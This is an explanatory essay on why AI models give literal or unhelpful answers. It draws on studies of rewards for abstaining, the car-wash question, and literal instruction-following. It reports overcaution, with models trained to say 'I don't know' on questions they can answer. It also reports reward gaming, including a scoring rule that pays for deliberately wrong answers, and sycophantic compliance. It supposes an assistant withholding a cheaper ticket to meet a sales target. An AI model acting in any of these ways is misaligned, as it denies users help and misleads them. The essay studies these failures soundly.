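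Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, varied the reward for "I don't know" while keeping 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one. They trained two small models, Granite and Qwen, on multiple-choice questions from medical entrance exams and tested them on about 100 others:

| Reward for "I don't know" | Granite: correct | Granite: wrong | Granite: "I don't know" | Qwen: correct | Qwen: wrong | Qwen: "I don't know" |
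|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 49% | 51% | 0% | 61% | 39% | 0% |
| −0.25 | 46% | 46% | 7% | 60% | 33% | 7% |
| 0 | 15% | 6% | 78% | 56% | 27% | 16% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 48% | 10% | 41% |

With a reward of 0.3, Granite never answered. Answering now increased the expected reward only if the model was at least 65% likely to be right, and Granite had originally got fewer than half of the questions right, so unless it could tell which answers it knew, it did best by answering none. Qwen started from a stronger position and kept answering more than half of the questions. It gave 17 percentage points fewer wrong answers than before training, but also 17 fewer correct ones. That is a good trade when mistakes do serious harm, but not when the asker can easily check the answer.

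On a set of harder maths problems, Granite almost never said "I don't know" before training. Training with a reward of −0.25 left its abstention rate at zero, and its share of correct answers rose from 46% to 66%. Jha and colleagues explain that the model abstained too rarely for the training to reinforce it. The strong conclusion fails here because training never led the model to the safe answer.

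The best counterexample is *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025), which trained a small Llama model that could consult retrieved documents. The model received 1 for a correct answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −1 for a wrong answer. On the main test, wrong answers fell from 43.5% to 19.4% and correct answers rose from 48.8% to 56.6%, so the model became both more truthful and more useful. On a set of questions that almost no method could answer, it said "I don't know" 84.5% of the time and was wrong the rest of the time.

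The result depended on the reward. When Wei and colleagues gave a reward of 0.5 for "I don't know", wrong answers fell by another 3.6 percentage points, but correct answers fell by 6.1. Models also gained less without retrieved documents. In that setting, Qwen's wrong answers fell from 61.4% to 12.9% on average across four tests, and its correct answers fell from 22.7% to 18.6%.

Even their main score, the share of correct answers minus the share of wrong ones, can rank a model that never answers above one that does. A model that says "I don't know" to everything scores zero. Without retrieved documents, 14 of the 16 combinations of model and method averaged below zero, and the only two above zero used the new training.

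Supervised training can also teach a model to abstain too much. Wei and colleagues tested an older method, R-Tuning, which uses "I don't know" as the target answer for questions the model can't answer. After training on factual questions, the model abstained on 91.3% of grade-school maths problems and solved 2.4%, down from 83.0% before training. Abstaining explains only part of the drop, because ordinary training on the same factual questions, without any "I don't know" answers, also reduced the share of problems solved, to 16.3%.

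### Losing answers the model still has

In the cases so far, a model usually had some reason to abstain. Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action*, found that a penalty for errors can also silence a model on questions it can answer. They describe a process with three stages:

1. The training mix contains enough hard questions that answering everything loses points on average, so the hard questions teach the model to answer less.
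2. The model's tendency to answer is partly shared across questions, so it also stops answering the easy ones.
3. Once the model almost never answers, it almost never earns a point for being right, so the reward no longer pulls it back. The usual penalty for drifting away from the original model fades at the same time.

In the main experiment, the researchers tracked 500 questions that a small Qwen model answered well. Before training, the median chance that the model would choose to answer one was nearly 100%. Within ten training steps, it fell below 1% in all three runs. But when the researchers forced the model to answer, it was still right 94% to 97% of the time. The drop didn't happen when they removed the reward signal from the hard questions.

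The average reward can rise throughout the collapse, because a model that loses points by answering raises its score to zero by not answering. A developer who watched only the reward would think training was going well. A larger Qwen model collapsed just as quickly and stayed nearly silent for about 6,000 steps before recovering, although Che and colleagues ran that experiment only once.

They chose the mix of questions to meet the conditions for a collapse, and the model had to decide with its first word whether to answer. They suggest that Wei and colleagues avoided the problem partly because retrieved documents made answering worthwhile on average. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) reports something similar in a less restrictive setting. A small Qwen model solved grade-school maths problems and could end with a number or "I don't know". Below a critical penalty, the model kept answering. At four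 times that penalty, it abstained even on problems it had always solved before training. These models are all small and dated, so the experiments show that the failure can happen but provide little evidence of how often it affects the strongest systems.

Che and colleagues' remedy is to train the model to answer every question and give a confidence level with each answer. The developer can then hide answers below a chosen threshold. With this method, the small model answered about 80% of questions, up from 47%, and its accuracy also rose.

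The details of the confidence score matter, however. A standard one, the Brier score, gives 1 minus the squared gap between the reported confidence and the result, which counts as 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. A model that is right with probability *q* and honestly reports *q* earns on average:

1 − *q*(1 − *q*)

If the system has a 40% chance of being right, it earns 0.76 on average by trying. If it deliberately gives a wrong answer and reports zero confidence, it earns a perfect 1. This is an extreme case of the strong conclusion, because a reward for honesty alone can favour a deliberately worthless answer. Che and colleagues avoid this by adding a larger bonus for being correct. With a bonus of 2, trying earns 1.56 on average, while the deliberate mistake still earns 1.

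Other papers change the reward for abstaining. *TIAR* (2026) sets it at 1 − 2*p*, where *p* is how often the model is right when it attempts the question. "I don't know" then scores 1 on a question the model never gets right and −0.8 on one it gets right nine times out of ten. *Abstain-R1* (2026) describes a reward for declining to answer and also saying what information is missing, which gives the asker something to act on.

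### Long answers full of true facts

A system that has to write several paragraphs can avoid falsehoods by saying less or by moving to a safer topic. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) reported both in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*. When they asked an early version of their model "Who is Leon Wildes?", it said that he was an immigration attorney and that details of his work were not readily available. It then gave many correct facts about immigration law.

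They trained a small Llama model with several different rewards. An automatic checker split each answer into claims and looked them up on the web, and GPT-4o judged whether the answer was better than the original model's:

| What the reward counted | Claims that were true | True claims per answer | Preferred to the original model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 45.0% | 23.5 | – |
| Accuracy | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
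| Accuracy and number of true claims | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| Accuracy and overall quality | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |

Rewarding accuracy alone made the answers much more accurate, but GPT-4o judged them worse than the originals. Adding a reward for more true claims improved both truth-based measures, but GPT-4o judged the answers even worse because the trained model added general facts that had little to do with the question.

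The answers grew longer partly because of how the researchers calculated accuracy. They divided the number of true claims by the total number of claims plus one. This penalized very short answers, since a single true claim scored 1/2 while 50 true claims scored 50/51. In a separate experiment, they trained the model on whichever of ten drafts had the highest share of true claims, without adding one to the total. The average number of true claims then fell from 23.5 to 17.5. Rewarding accuracy can therefore shorten answers or pad them with irrelevant facts, depending on a small detail of the formula.

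The reward for overall quality solved most of the problem. This is less surprising than it looks, because another language model judged during training whether each answer was better than the original model's, which is close to what GPT-4o judged at the end. Rewards that count only whether an answer covers the desired points have the opposite weakness to rewards for literal truth, because they don't penalize unnecessary or incorrect content. To counter this, *Eat Your Precision* (2026) also requires each part of the answer to be necessary and correct.

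### Scoring an explanation by an exam

The obvious objection to the whole argument is that developers can choose a better objective. They often do, and preference training is the most common example. But raters can like an answer without learning anything from it. Armstrong's 2017 proposal instead scores an explanation by how well the listener can then answer questions about the subject. It uses two AIs, a teacher and a translator:

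1. Both AIs start with the same beliefs about the subject.
2. Someone assembles an enormous set of yes-or-no questions that those beliefs leave at about 50–50. The set includes the opposite of every question, so half of the correct answers are always "yes".
3. The teacher receives new evidence and updates its beliefs.
4. The teacher explains what it has learned to a human listener, without knowing which question will come up.
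5. A question comes up at random. The translator puts it into words that the listener can understand, without having seen the new evidence or had any contact with the listener.
6. Both AIs earn a reward if the listener answers correctly.

The precautions block ways to cheat. The teacher can't get the listener to memorise every answer because there are too many questions, and a listener who always said no would be right only half the time. The translator can't slip the answer into its wording because it doesn't know the answer. Running the exam for every explanation would take too long, so Armstrong suggests holding it occasionally and without warning.

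This objective gives low scores to the simplest useless answers. A listener who hears a tautology learns nothing and answers about 50% of the questions correctly, as does a voter who receives a list of atomic positions. The cancer plan should also score badly if enough of the questions ask whether anyone will still be alive.

That condition is a serious weakness, because the exam treats every question as equally important. If an explanation lets the listener answer a share *s* of the questions and guess the rest, the expected score is *s* + (1 − *s*) ÷ 2. Suppose 40% of the questions are about air pressure in Antarctica and 1% are about whether people are still free. A lesson on air pressure scores 70% and a lesson on freedom scores 50.5%, so the teacher does better by teaching air pressure.

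Armstrong raised this problem in a follow-up, *Understanding the important facts* (2017), and suggested an extra test. A listener understands the important facts if no short, informative statement would radically change their view of how good the outcome is. "Everyone will be dead" would change someone's view of the cancer plan, so a teacher that left it out would fail the test.

But a true statement can also mislead by presenting the facts in the worst light. In Armstrong's example, the AI says that everyone is under the influence of brain slugs, then adds that these are popular hats for storing backup memories. He therefore allows for further statements that undo the change. This makes the rule much harder to apply, because someone must decide when the corrections are complete. It also requires measuring how good the listener thinks the outcome is, whereas the original exam only involved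 marking answers right or wrong.

The listener might also pass without understanding anything. A commenter on *True understanding comes from passing exams* suggested that the teacher could have the listener memorise a coded string as a row of imaginary objects. The translator could then turn a technical question into "is the third object in the memory palace a warm color". Armstrong replied that this would be brittle, since both AIs would have to know the exact sequence, but he agreed it could work. He didn't know whether memorised data would work better than real understanding when there were a billion questions to choose from.

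Finding the questions may be the hardest part. In a separate comment on the post, a reader struggled to think of a subject where a machine could generate huge numbers of precise questions that people could understand only after translation. The reader instead thought of questions like whether the 2,356th parameter of a complicated system would exceed 21.783 at a certain time.

One question would be enough to test an answer about the great-grandmother's birthplace: which archive should the asker write to? An answer that let the asker work this out would be useful almost by definition, while the tautology and "somewhere in Europe" would both fail. But whoever writes the test has to know that the asker wants a birth certificate.

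## Whether understanding the purpose prevents a literal answer

One objection to worrying about literal answers is that any system capable enough to matter will know why people ask their questions. Working out what people mean is part of understanding language, and a system that did it badly would do many other things badly too. For example, many people who ask where a great-grandmother was born want to find her records, and a capable system would presumably know that. On this view, it wouldn't tell someone who needs to write to an archive that she was born "somewhere in Europe".

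### Knowing what people mean and aiming at it

Loosemore (2014), in *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*, made a strong version of this argument about AI far more capable than people. He was responding to stories in which programmers tell an AI to make everyone happy and it puts everyone on a drip of dopamine, a brain chemical associated with pleasure. The drip satisfies the wording of the instruction but defeats its purpose. Loosemore found it inconsistent to suppose that an AI could be too clever for anyone to stop, yet believe that forcing the drip on people might be kind.

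Loosemore then imagined the programmers objecting that they hadn't intended the drip. The AI knows that its reasoning can go wrong and that its more abstract concepts are fuzzy, so their objection is good evidence of a design error. The story works only if the AI replies "I don't care". Loosemore thought that no coherent system could give that reply while knowing that it was fallible, and that it would most likely notice the contradiction and repair itself.

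*Is the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility Taken Seriously?*, a response to Loosemore's paper, denies that the AI has to be overconfident. It describes the view of Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who wrote several of the stories Loosemore attacked. On this view, the AI listens to the protests and correctly concludes that its programmers now regard the goal as a mistake. It still carries out its plan, because nobody gave it the goal of doing what its programmers intended.

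An AI can understand the purpose of a question and still answer it literally, because acting on that understanding also requires the goal of giving the person what they want. For example, a witness who is asked whether they know the time may understand that the questioner wants to be told the time, but answer only "yes" because their lawyer has taught them to.

If developers write down a goal before the system can understand what they mean, the system will still pursue the goal as written after it works out what they meant. They could add an instruction to do what they mean, but they would have to write it in a form the early system could follow, and any mistake in that instruction would remain too.

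A more practical version of the objection deals with goals as well as beliefs. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012), Karnofsky, who then ran the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued that software developers often can't separate intelligence from helpfulness. As he understood it, the programmers of IBM's quiz-playing system Watson judged its intelligence by whether it answered as a well-informed person would. The voice assistant Siri could be judged only by how much it helped people. When developers work this way, selecting for intelligence also selects for serving the user.

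Large language models learn a great deal about what people mean by predicting human writing, and developers then train them on human judgements of their answers. A model already understands much of what people want when this second stage shapes its behaviour, so the argument about timing has much less force here than it does against a goal written by hand. But this training aims only partly at the asker's purpose, because human judges can reward only what looks useful to them and developers also use other rewards.

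Even a system that only answers questions can have the wrong aim. In a published exchange (Karnofsky and Tallinn, 2011), Karnofsky imagined an AI that worked like Google Maps. The user would state a goal, look at the proposed plan and its predicted results, and add constraints if they disliked it. Jaan Tallinn, a programmer, replied that such a system might still have an implicit goal, such as maximising the probability that its answer is true, which is again the literal objective.

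Karnofsky's design included a step he described as "just a human-quality function for understanding what the speaker wants". Yudkowsky's *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’* called this step "magical", meaning that nobody had said how it would work. The reply used a reader's example, in which someone asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The AI predicts that the person will end their own life if told they will certainly die soon, so it tells them this, which gets rid of the disease at no cost. This AI understands people well enough to predict what they will do, but it uses that understanding to satisfy the wording of the question.

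Karnofsky's user could reject a plan like that after seeing the predicted results. This is a safeguard when the results make the fault obvious, but the user still has to notice it, just as someone questioning a literal witness has to notice that a second question is needed.

### Three ways to miss the purpose

A respondent can fail to recognise the purpose, recognise it but not use it, or recognise it and choose not to serve it. A passer-by might say "yes" to "can you tell me the time?" for any of these reasons:

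| What goes wrong | What the passer-by is doing | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Doesn't recognise the purpose | Takes the question to be about ability | Better understanding |
| Recognises it but doesn't use it | Knows that strangers who ask this want the time, but answers by reflex | Thinking of the purpose before answering |
| Recognises it but doesn't serve it | Knows that the stranger wants the time and would rather not give it | A different aim |

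Better understanding directly helps only the passer-by who misreads the question. All three give the same one-word answer, so to tell them apart, a researcher can ask in a separate question what the stranger wanted. Someone who can't say has failed to recognise the purpose. If they can say, and a reminder is enough to change their answer, they probably weren't using what they knew. If they answer badly only when they stand to gain from it, they are probably pursuing another aim.

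### Walking to the car wash

In February 2026 a user of the social network Mastodon told four chatbots that he wanted to wash his car and that the car wash was 50 metres away. He asked, "Should I walk or drive?" ChatGPT, Claude, Mistral and Perplexity all recommended walking, although he needed to have the car with him to wash it there.

In *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, Wunderlich asked many more systems the question and made each one choose between the two options. On the first attempt, 11 of the 53 models chose driving. Over ten further attempts each, five models always chose it, 15 sometimes did and 33 never did. A polling company, Rapidata, gave the same choice to 10,000 people, and 71.5% said "drive", a rate that only seven of the models beat.

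More than a quarter of the people asked chose walking, though nearly all of them must have known that a car wash needs a car. Many probably saw a short distance and two buttons and answered by reflex, so a wrong answer from a model doesn't prove that it lacks the knowledge either.

"Walk" is the wrong answer because the user began by saying that he wanted to wash his car. It would be sensible advice on how to cover 50 metres, but anyone who followed it would have to go back for the car. Unlike "Yes, I can", it isn't strictly a literally true but useless answer, since the user's purpose is part of the wording and "walk" is false as advice on washing a car.

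The question is still informative because it states the user's purpose, so the model doesn't have to guess it. A system that overlooks a stated purpose is unlikely to use an inferred one reliably. Some people on social media suggested that the model should ask why the user was going to the car wash. In IBM's *The viral “car wash” LLM challenge doesn’t mean what you think*, IBM scientist Chris Hay said that this "would get annoying really quickly". The user had also already given the reason.

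Some of the wrong replies reflect the fact that the car has to be at the wash. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote that driving might make sense if the car had to go through an automatic wash, but still chose walking. Claude Opus 4.5 suggested walking there and then driving the car through. Perplexity's Sonar Pro correctly chose driving, but for the odd reason that producing the food to replace the calories burned by walking supposedly causes more pollution than a 50-metre drive.

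*Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (Jo, 2026) provides a rough check on whether the model had the relevant knowledge. Without special instructions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 recommended walking to the car wash in all 20 trials. When Jo then asked "How will I get my car washed if I am walking?", the model corrected itself in 19 of them. Jo acknowledges that the follow-up practically gives away the answer, but a model that knew nothing about car washes couldn't have used the hint.

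### How much the purpose counts

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, measured how strongly the purpose influences the choice. They used seven models whose internal probabilities researchers can inspect. Instead of letting each model write a reply, they compared how likely it was to answer with each word:

score = log(probability of "walk") − log(probability of "drive")

With the car wash 100 metres away, six of the seven models had positive scores, meaning they favoured walking, on all six phrasings of the question. The seventh, GPT-OSS-120B, favoured driving on all six. When Li and colleagues added similar questions about filling the tank and replacing a flat tyre, the other six models got only 9 of 108 right.

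The researchers then varied the distance from 10 metres to 100 kilometres and compared trips to the car wash with trips to a coffee shop. A long distance is a good reason to drive to a coffee shop, but distance should make no difference to someone going to wash a car. A model that properly accounted for the purpose of the trip would therefore favour driving to the car wash as firmly at 10 metres as at 10 kilometres.

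None of the models did this. The table gives the shortest tested distance at which each one favoured driving, and how far the car wash moved its score on average compared with the coffee shop:

| Model | Drives to the car wash from | Drives to the coffee shop from | Change in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 1 km | 10 km | −10.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 200 m | 1 km | −4.9 |
| Qwen3-14B | 500 m | 3 km | −7.1 |
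| Qwen3-32B | 2 km | 5 km | −2.9 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 1 km | 3 km | −2.4 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 3 km | never | −2.0 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 10 m | 500 m | −2.5 |

The purpose affects every model's answer, since all of them favour driving at shorter distances when the destination is a car wash. But it is only one factor, and a short distance can outweigh it.

GPT-OSS-120B gives the right answer even though the purpose of the trip affects its score no more than it affects the other models' scores. Changing the destination from a coffee shop to a car wash shifts its score towards driving by 2.5, slightly less than the 2.9 shift for Qwen3-32B. The two models differ mainly in how strongly they favour walking to begin with. For a coffee shop 10 metres away, Qwen3-32B scores 8.4 and GPT-OSS-120B only 0.9. The shift is therefore enough to make GPT-OSS-120B favour driving, but it leaves Qwen3-32B with a clear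 preference for walking.

Li and colleagues also replaced parts of the question. Changing the distance pushed every model towards driving, while changing the goal usually had a smaller and less consistent effect. Because the size of the difference depended heavily on the replacement words, the researchers treat it only as a rough indication that distance affects the answer more than the goal does.

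These scores describe a model's first reaction, without written reasoning, and don't always predict how it answers when it can reason in writing. GPT-OSS-120B chose driving in only one of ten attempts in Wunderlich's test, where models also had to give their reasoning.

### Making the model state the goal

If a model can identify the purpose of a question but doesn't use it, making it write the purpose down before answering should help. Jo tested this with STAR, a format for interview answers that stands for situation, task, action and result. With no instructions, or only an instruction to act as an expert adviser, Claude Sonnet 4.5 never recommended driving. With STAR added to the adviser instruction, it recommended driving in 17 of 20 trials.

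Adding facts to the adviser instruction instead, including the make of the user's car and where it was parked, produced only six correct answers out of 20. Giving the model a reason to use the facts evidently helped more than supplying them. The "task" lines the model wrote also support this. In all 17 correct answers with these lines, the task was mainly to get the car to the car wash, while in the three wrong ones it was to get the person there.

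The format did much worse in a real product. In *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning*, Jo (2026) first gave the short STAR prompt to a newer model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, which recommended driving in all 20 trials and then in all 100 further trials. Jo then put the same format inside an interview-coaching product's instructions, which are more than 60 lines long. The model got none of 20 trials right with one user's profile and six right with another's.

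Jo blames instructions such as "Lead with specifics", which encourage the model to give its conclusion before it reasons. In one trial outside the main experiment, the model began with "Short answer: Walk", worked through the four steps, noticed that the car had to be there, and ended by recommending driving. That fits Jo's explanation well. But none of the 20 replies with the first profile mentioned that the car had to be at the car wash, so in those the model never reached the right reasoning, even after giving its conclusion. The product's instructions also cast the model as a job candidate and set a length of 30 to 60 words for most answers, so several things besides the order of conclusion and reasoning could have caused the failure.

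Testing a remedy on this question alone can't show whether the model used the purpose, because a prompt that made it recommend driving everywhere would also score 100%. Jo never asked about a trip where walking was right. Li and colleagues therefore wrote 100 pairs of everyday choices. In each pair, one small edit removes a hidden requirement and reverses the better choice, so a model that uses the purpose should change its answer. For example, a lamp replaces a couch that is too heavy to carry.

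The table shows how often five respondents chose the option that the hidden requirement calls for. The gaps come from unrounded figures, and a perfect respondent would have a gap of 100 points:

| Respondent | When the requirement applies | When it doesn't | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99% | 12% | 88 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 18% | 82 |
| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 31% | 61 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80% | 39% | 41 |
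| People | 96% | 10% | 87 |

Claude Opus 4.6 gets a perfect score on the cases where the requirement applies. In the matching cases where it doesn't apply, the model sometimes acts as if it did, as though someone had to bring their car to the car wash to buy a gift card. All ten models the researchers tested made this mistake more often than they missed a real requirement. The figures for people somewhat overstate how well people do, because the researchers kept only the pairs on which people mostly agreed.

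Models still had the most trouble with requirements like the one in the car wash question, where an object has to be at the destination. They chose correctly in 73% of those cases, compared with 92% to 100% for other kinds of requirement. When asked about having new tyres fitted across the street, they recommended driving only 46% of the time on average.

Stating the goal helped very little on this test. Li and colleagues tried three prompts on four models. One prompt asked the model to break the goal into steps, much as STAR does. Only one of the 12 combinations of prompt and model clearly widened the gap, by about four points. Most of these models already chose well when the requirement applied, so they had less to gain than Sonnet 4.5 did, but the result still makes it doubtful that the format taught Sonnet to use the purpose in general.

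Success on the original question now proves little. IBM's Marina Danilevsky says models have learned the question because it is all over the internet. The paired test used the models available in July 2026, and the newest of them still missed some new questions with the same structure. The test doesn't show how the strongest models of late 2026 would do.

### Noticing the problem and carrying on

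A model can mention the decisive fact and still give an answer that ignores it. Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, counted how often this happens. They wrote 1,145 requests for plans or calculations that can't achieve their purpose, such as filling a battery-electric car at a petrol station or carrying water in a slotted spoon. Each request includes numbers that can prompt the model to start calculating. A good reply points out the problem and declines to produce the plan.

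Claude Opus 4.7, the best of 12 models, did this in 54.8% of cases, and eight models managed it in fewer than 30%. These rates exaggerate the everyday problem, because the researchers selected requests that had already caught out a strong model. The replies that recognised the problem are more revealing. The last column gives the share of them that went ahead anyway, leaving aside replies that spotted the problem only after working through the numbers:

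| Model | Recognised the problem and declined | Recognised it and went ahead | Share that went ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 54.8% | 13.5% | 20% |
| GPT-5.5 | 45.5% | 21.7% | 32% |
| GLM-5.1 | 27.1% | 44.0% | 62% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 14.4% | 33.2% | 70% |

Wu and colleagues report a much higher figure for GLM-5.1, 86.2%, but their calculation excludes cases where the model recognised the problem and declined. By either measure, recognising the problem was often not enough to prevent a literal answer. GPT-5's advice about the splinter had the same fault.

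Why the models went ahead is less clear. Wu and colleagues call this behaviour "sycophantic compliance", which suggests that the model is trying to please the user. They retested four of the models on these cases, either telling the model what was wrong or asking about the underlying fact on its own. More than 90% of the replies were then correct. They conclude that the models had the knowledge but the original request suppressed it. That is plausible, but the models had already recognised the problem in their first replies, so finding that they could recognise it again doesn't explain why they went ahead.

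There are at least two explanations. The model may have started calculating because the question contained numbers, and so failed to use what it knew. Consistent with this, the share of good replies fell as the number of irrelevant figures rose. Alternatively, the model may have learned in training that people like a finished plan. It would then be pursuing an aim of its own, producing something that earns approval, at the expense of what the user wanted to do.

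Two models did much better when told to check whether each request was feasible. But all 1,145 requests were impossible, so a model that declined everything would have got a perfect score. As with the car wash, a fair test of this instruction would also need matching requests that are feasible.

The car wash answers look more like a failure to use the purpose than a refusal to serve it, since a model has no obvious reason to want someone to arrive without a car. To detect a refusal, a test has to give the model something to gain from the less helpful reading. Suppose a railway's assistant gets the question "do you have any cheaper tickets?" from a customer looking at the 9:00 train. "Not on this train" is true, but a ticket for the 9:20 costs half as much. A researcher could compare three things:

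1. what the assistant says the customer wants, when the researcher asks it separately
2. how often it mentions the 9:20 under ordinary instructions
3. how often it mentions the 9:20 when the railway has told it to sell as many full-price tickets as possible

If an assistant knows what the customer wants and usually mentions the 9:20, but stops when it has a sales target, it has recognised the purpose of the question and chosen a convenient reading. It is essential to test the assistant under ordinary instructions too, because one that never mentions the 9:20 may just be poor at thinking of alternatives.

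Two results suggest that failures to recognise or use a question's purpose will become rarer as models become more capable. Wu and colleagues found that the models best at avoiding their traps were also the most capable in general, and Sonnet 4.6 did better than Sonnet 4.5 with the same short prompt. But an assistant with a sales target needs a good grasp of language to find a reply that is true, fits the question and still keeps the customer away from the cheaper train, so a more capable one could give such replies more often and more convincingly.

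## How training makes deployed models more or less literal

How literally a model reads a request depends partly on what its developer wants. In *Using GPT-4.1*, a guide for software developers, OpenAI says it trained GPT-4.1, released in April 2025, to follow instructions "more closely and more literally than its predecessors", which had more freely inferred what people meant. In April 2026 Anthropic reported a similar change in Claude Opus 4.7. Earlier Claude models had read instructions loosely or skipped parts of them, but Opus 4.7 took them literally, so Anthropic told users to revise prompts written for older models.

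Many of these instructions come from developers rather than users. A shop that puts a chatbot on its website writes standing instructions that the model applies to every customer's question. A customer can therefore get a useless answer because the model took the shop's instructions literally.

### What developers gain and lose

The main benefit of a more literal model is that it is easier to control. OpenAI says that if GPT-4.1 does something unexpected, one firm, clear sentence is almost always enough to correct it. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Opus 4.8* says that the model's literalism brings "precision and less thrash" and suits jobs such as extracting data in a fixed format. For example, a program that copies the totals from ten thousand invoices into a spreadsheet shouldn't write a summary of one invoice instead.

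But a literal model follows a rule even where its author would have made an exception. OpenAI gives the example of telling a model that it must call a tool (a function it can run, such as one that looks up a customer's bill) before replying to the user. If the customer hasn't given an account number, the model may make one up or run the search with the field empty. The rule's author presumably wanted answers based on real records, and a made-up number defeats that purpose. OpenAI says other models do this too, and suggests adding an instruction to ask for any missing information.

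Anthropic describes a less obvious case, in which a team asks a model to review code for bugs but to "only report high-severity issues", perhaps because an older model kept flagging trivial points of style. According to Anthropic, Opus 4.8 may investigate the code just as thoroughly, find the bugs, and then leave out those it considers too minor. Precision typically rises, but recall (the share of real bugs it reports) can fall, even though the model has become better at finding bugs.

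Suppose the code contains 20 real bugs. The older model finds 12 and reports them all, so its recall is 60%. The newer one finds 16 but rates only eight of them as serious, so it reports eight and its recall is 40%. The shorter report is accurate and follows the instruction. But the team may have wanted to hear about some of the other eight, and they can't tell from the report that the model found any of them.

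Anthropic recommends asking the model to report everything it finds, with its confidence and an estimate of severity, and filtering the list afterwards. A team that wants the model to do the filtering can replace "high-severity" with a concrete threshold, such as any bug that could cause incorrect behaviour, a failed test or a misleading result. Both remedies work by stating more of the purpose in the prompt, which takes effort and requires the team to notice the problem first.

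A developer can apparently make a model stick more closely to clear instructions while improving its judgement about unclear ones. Anthropic says in *Best practices for using Claude Opus 4.7 with Claude Code* (2026) that Opus 4.7 handles ambiguity better than Opus 4.6. Opus 4.7 also did better than any other model in Wu and colleagues' test of requests that couldn't achieve their purpose.

### What the companies say about newer models

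The descriptions have become more mixed since then. OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.5* again describes a model that interprets prompts in a "literal and thorough manner". It also advises developers to describe the outcome they want and leave the steps to the model. This advice suits a literal model, which will serve the developer's purpose if the prompt states it.

OpenAI's *Using GPT-6.2*, which covers the company's newest models, says that GPT-6.2 Astra may propose a next step and wait for confirmation when the user's intent is unclear. This is a different problem from literalness, and the document doesn't call the models literal. Developers who find the waiting annoying can tell the model to make reasonable, reversible assumptions, state them and continue.

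Anthropic's newer models sometimes have the opposite problem and do more than the user asked. According to Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Opus 5*, Opus 5 may still take "only report high-severity issues" literally, but the same model can also add steps that nobody requested or apply its own view of what the task should be. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5* mentions a model that occasionally drafts an email nobody asked for, and its *Prompting Claude Fable 5.1* mentions one that sometimes fixes nearby code while adding a requested feature.

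Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*, which covers models up to Claude Fable 5.2, includes an example similar to "can you tell me the time?" If a user says "can you suggest some changes", Claude will sometimes only suggest changes, even though the user may have wanted Claude to make them. This is much less clearly a mistake than answering "yes" when asked for the time, since plenty of people who ask for suggestions want to read them first. A user who wanted the edits has to send one more message, while a user who didn't want them may have to undo them.

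Anthropic offers developers two opposite instructions for Claude. One tells it to make changes by default and infer the most useful action when the request is unclear. The other tells it not to change files unless clearly asked. A developer can therefore make the same model more or less literal without retraining it.

Anthropic also recommends giving reasons for instructions. "Never use ellipses" is less effective than explaining that a text-to-speech engine will read the reply aloud and can't pronounce ellipses. Claude can generalise from the explanation, for example by avoiding other symbols the engine can't pronounce.

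These are the companies' own descriptions of their models, and they include no rates. They are good evidence of what developers notice and complain about, but not enough to establish how much more literal Opus 4.7 is than Opus 4.6, or whether GPT-6.2 is less literal than GPT-5.5.

### Training on checkable instructions

One kind of training that can make models too literal uses checkable instructions, which a program can verify. "Use fewer than 100 words" is checkable, whereas "be tactful" is not. The training works roughly like this:

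1. Take an ordinary request, such as a maths problem or a request for a recipe.
2. Add one or more checkable instructions.
3. Have the model write several replies.
4. Run a short program for each added instruction to see whether the reply satisfies it.
5. Train the model towards the replies that satisfied the most.

None of these steps checks whether the reply solves the maths problem or contains a recipe. In that respect the reward is narrower than even a literal objective, which would compare the reply with the whole wording of the request.

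In *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025) describe a failure by a model trained in this way. The request asked how far a flower shop should cut its prices to make the most profit. It also asked for at least 972 words, at least six highlighted sections, the word "interview" at least five times, and the words "call", "implement", "physical" and "shoulder". The model kept repeating the required words in bold and never mentioned the price of flowers.

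The researchers started with Tülu, an 8-billion-parameter model that had already gone through preference training. They measured the results with two tests of checkable instructions, IFEval and IFBench, and one test of general requests, AlpacaEval 2. IFEval's 25 kinds of instruction also appeared in the training. IFBench uses 58 kinds that the model had not trained on. In AlpacaEval 2, a language model judges the quality of the answers.

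| Tülu's training | IFEval | IFBench | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating example answers | 72.8 | 20.7 | 12.4 |
| The same, then preference training | 81.1 | 25.5 | 33.5 |
| Both, then checkable instructions | 92.2 | 44.6 | 21.3 |
| Both, then checkable instructions with a preference reward | 86.1 | 30 | 31.6 |

Preference training raised the model's AlpacaEval score by 21 points, and training on checkable instructions then lowered it by 12. That drop is more than a third of the score, though Pyatkin and colleagues describe it as slight harm. The model hadn't become much less capable, since its score on grade-school maths problems fell by only about one point.

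The last row shows the researchers' remedy. They added a reward model, which is a model that predicts how much people would like a reply. Suppose a request has one checkable instruction, and satisfying it is worth 1 point. The rewards are then:

| Reply | Reward |
|---|---|
| Satisfies the instruction, and the reward model scores it above 7 | 2 |
| Satisfies the instruction, but the reward model scores it 7 or below | 0.5 |
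| Doesn't satisfy the instruction, however good it is otherwise | 0 |

This restored most of the AlpacaEval score but lost most of the gain on IFBench. It still ranks a useless reply that satisfies the instruction above an excellent one that doesn't. That ordering makes sense if another program will reject any reply of the wrong length, but not if the user would accept 105 words instead of 100.

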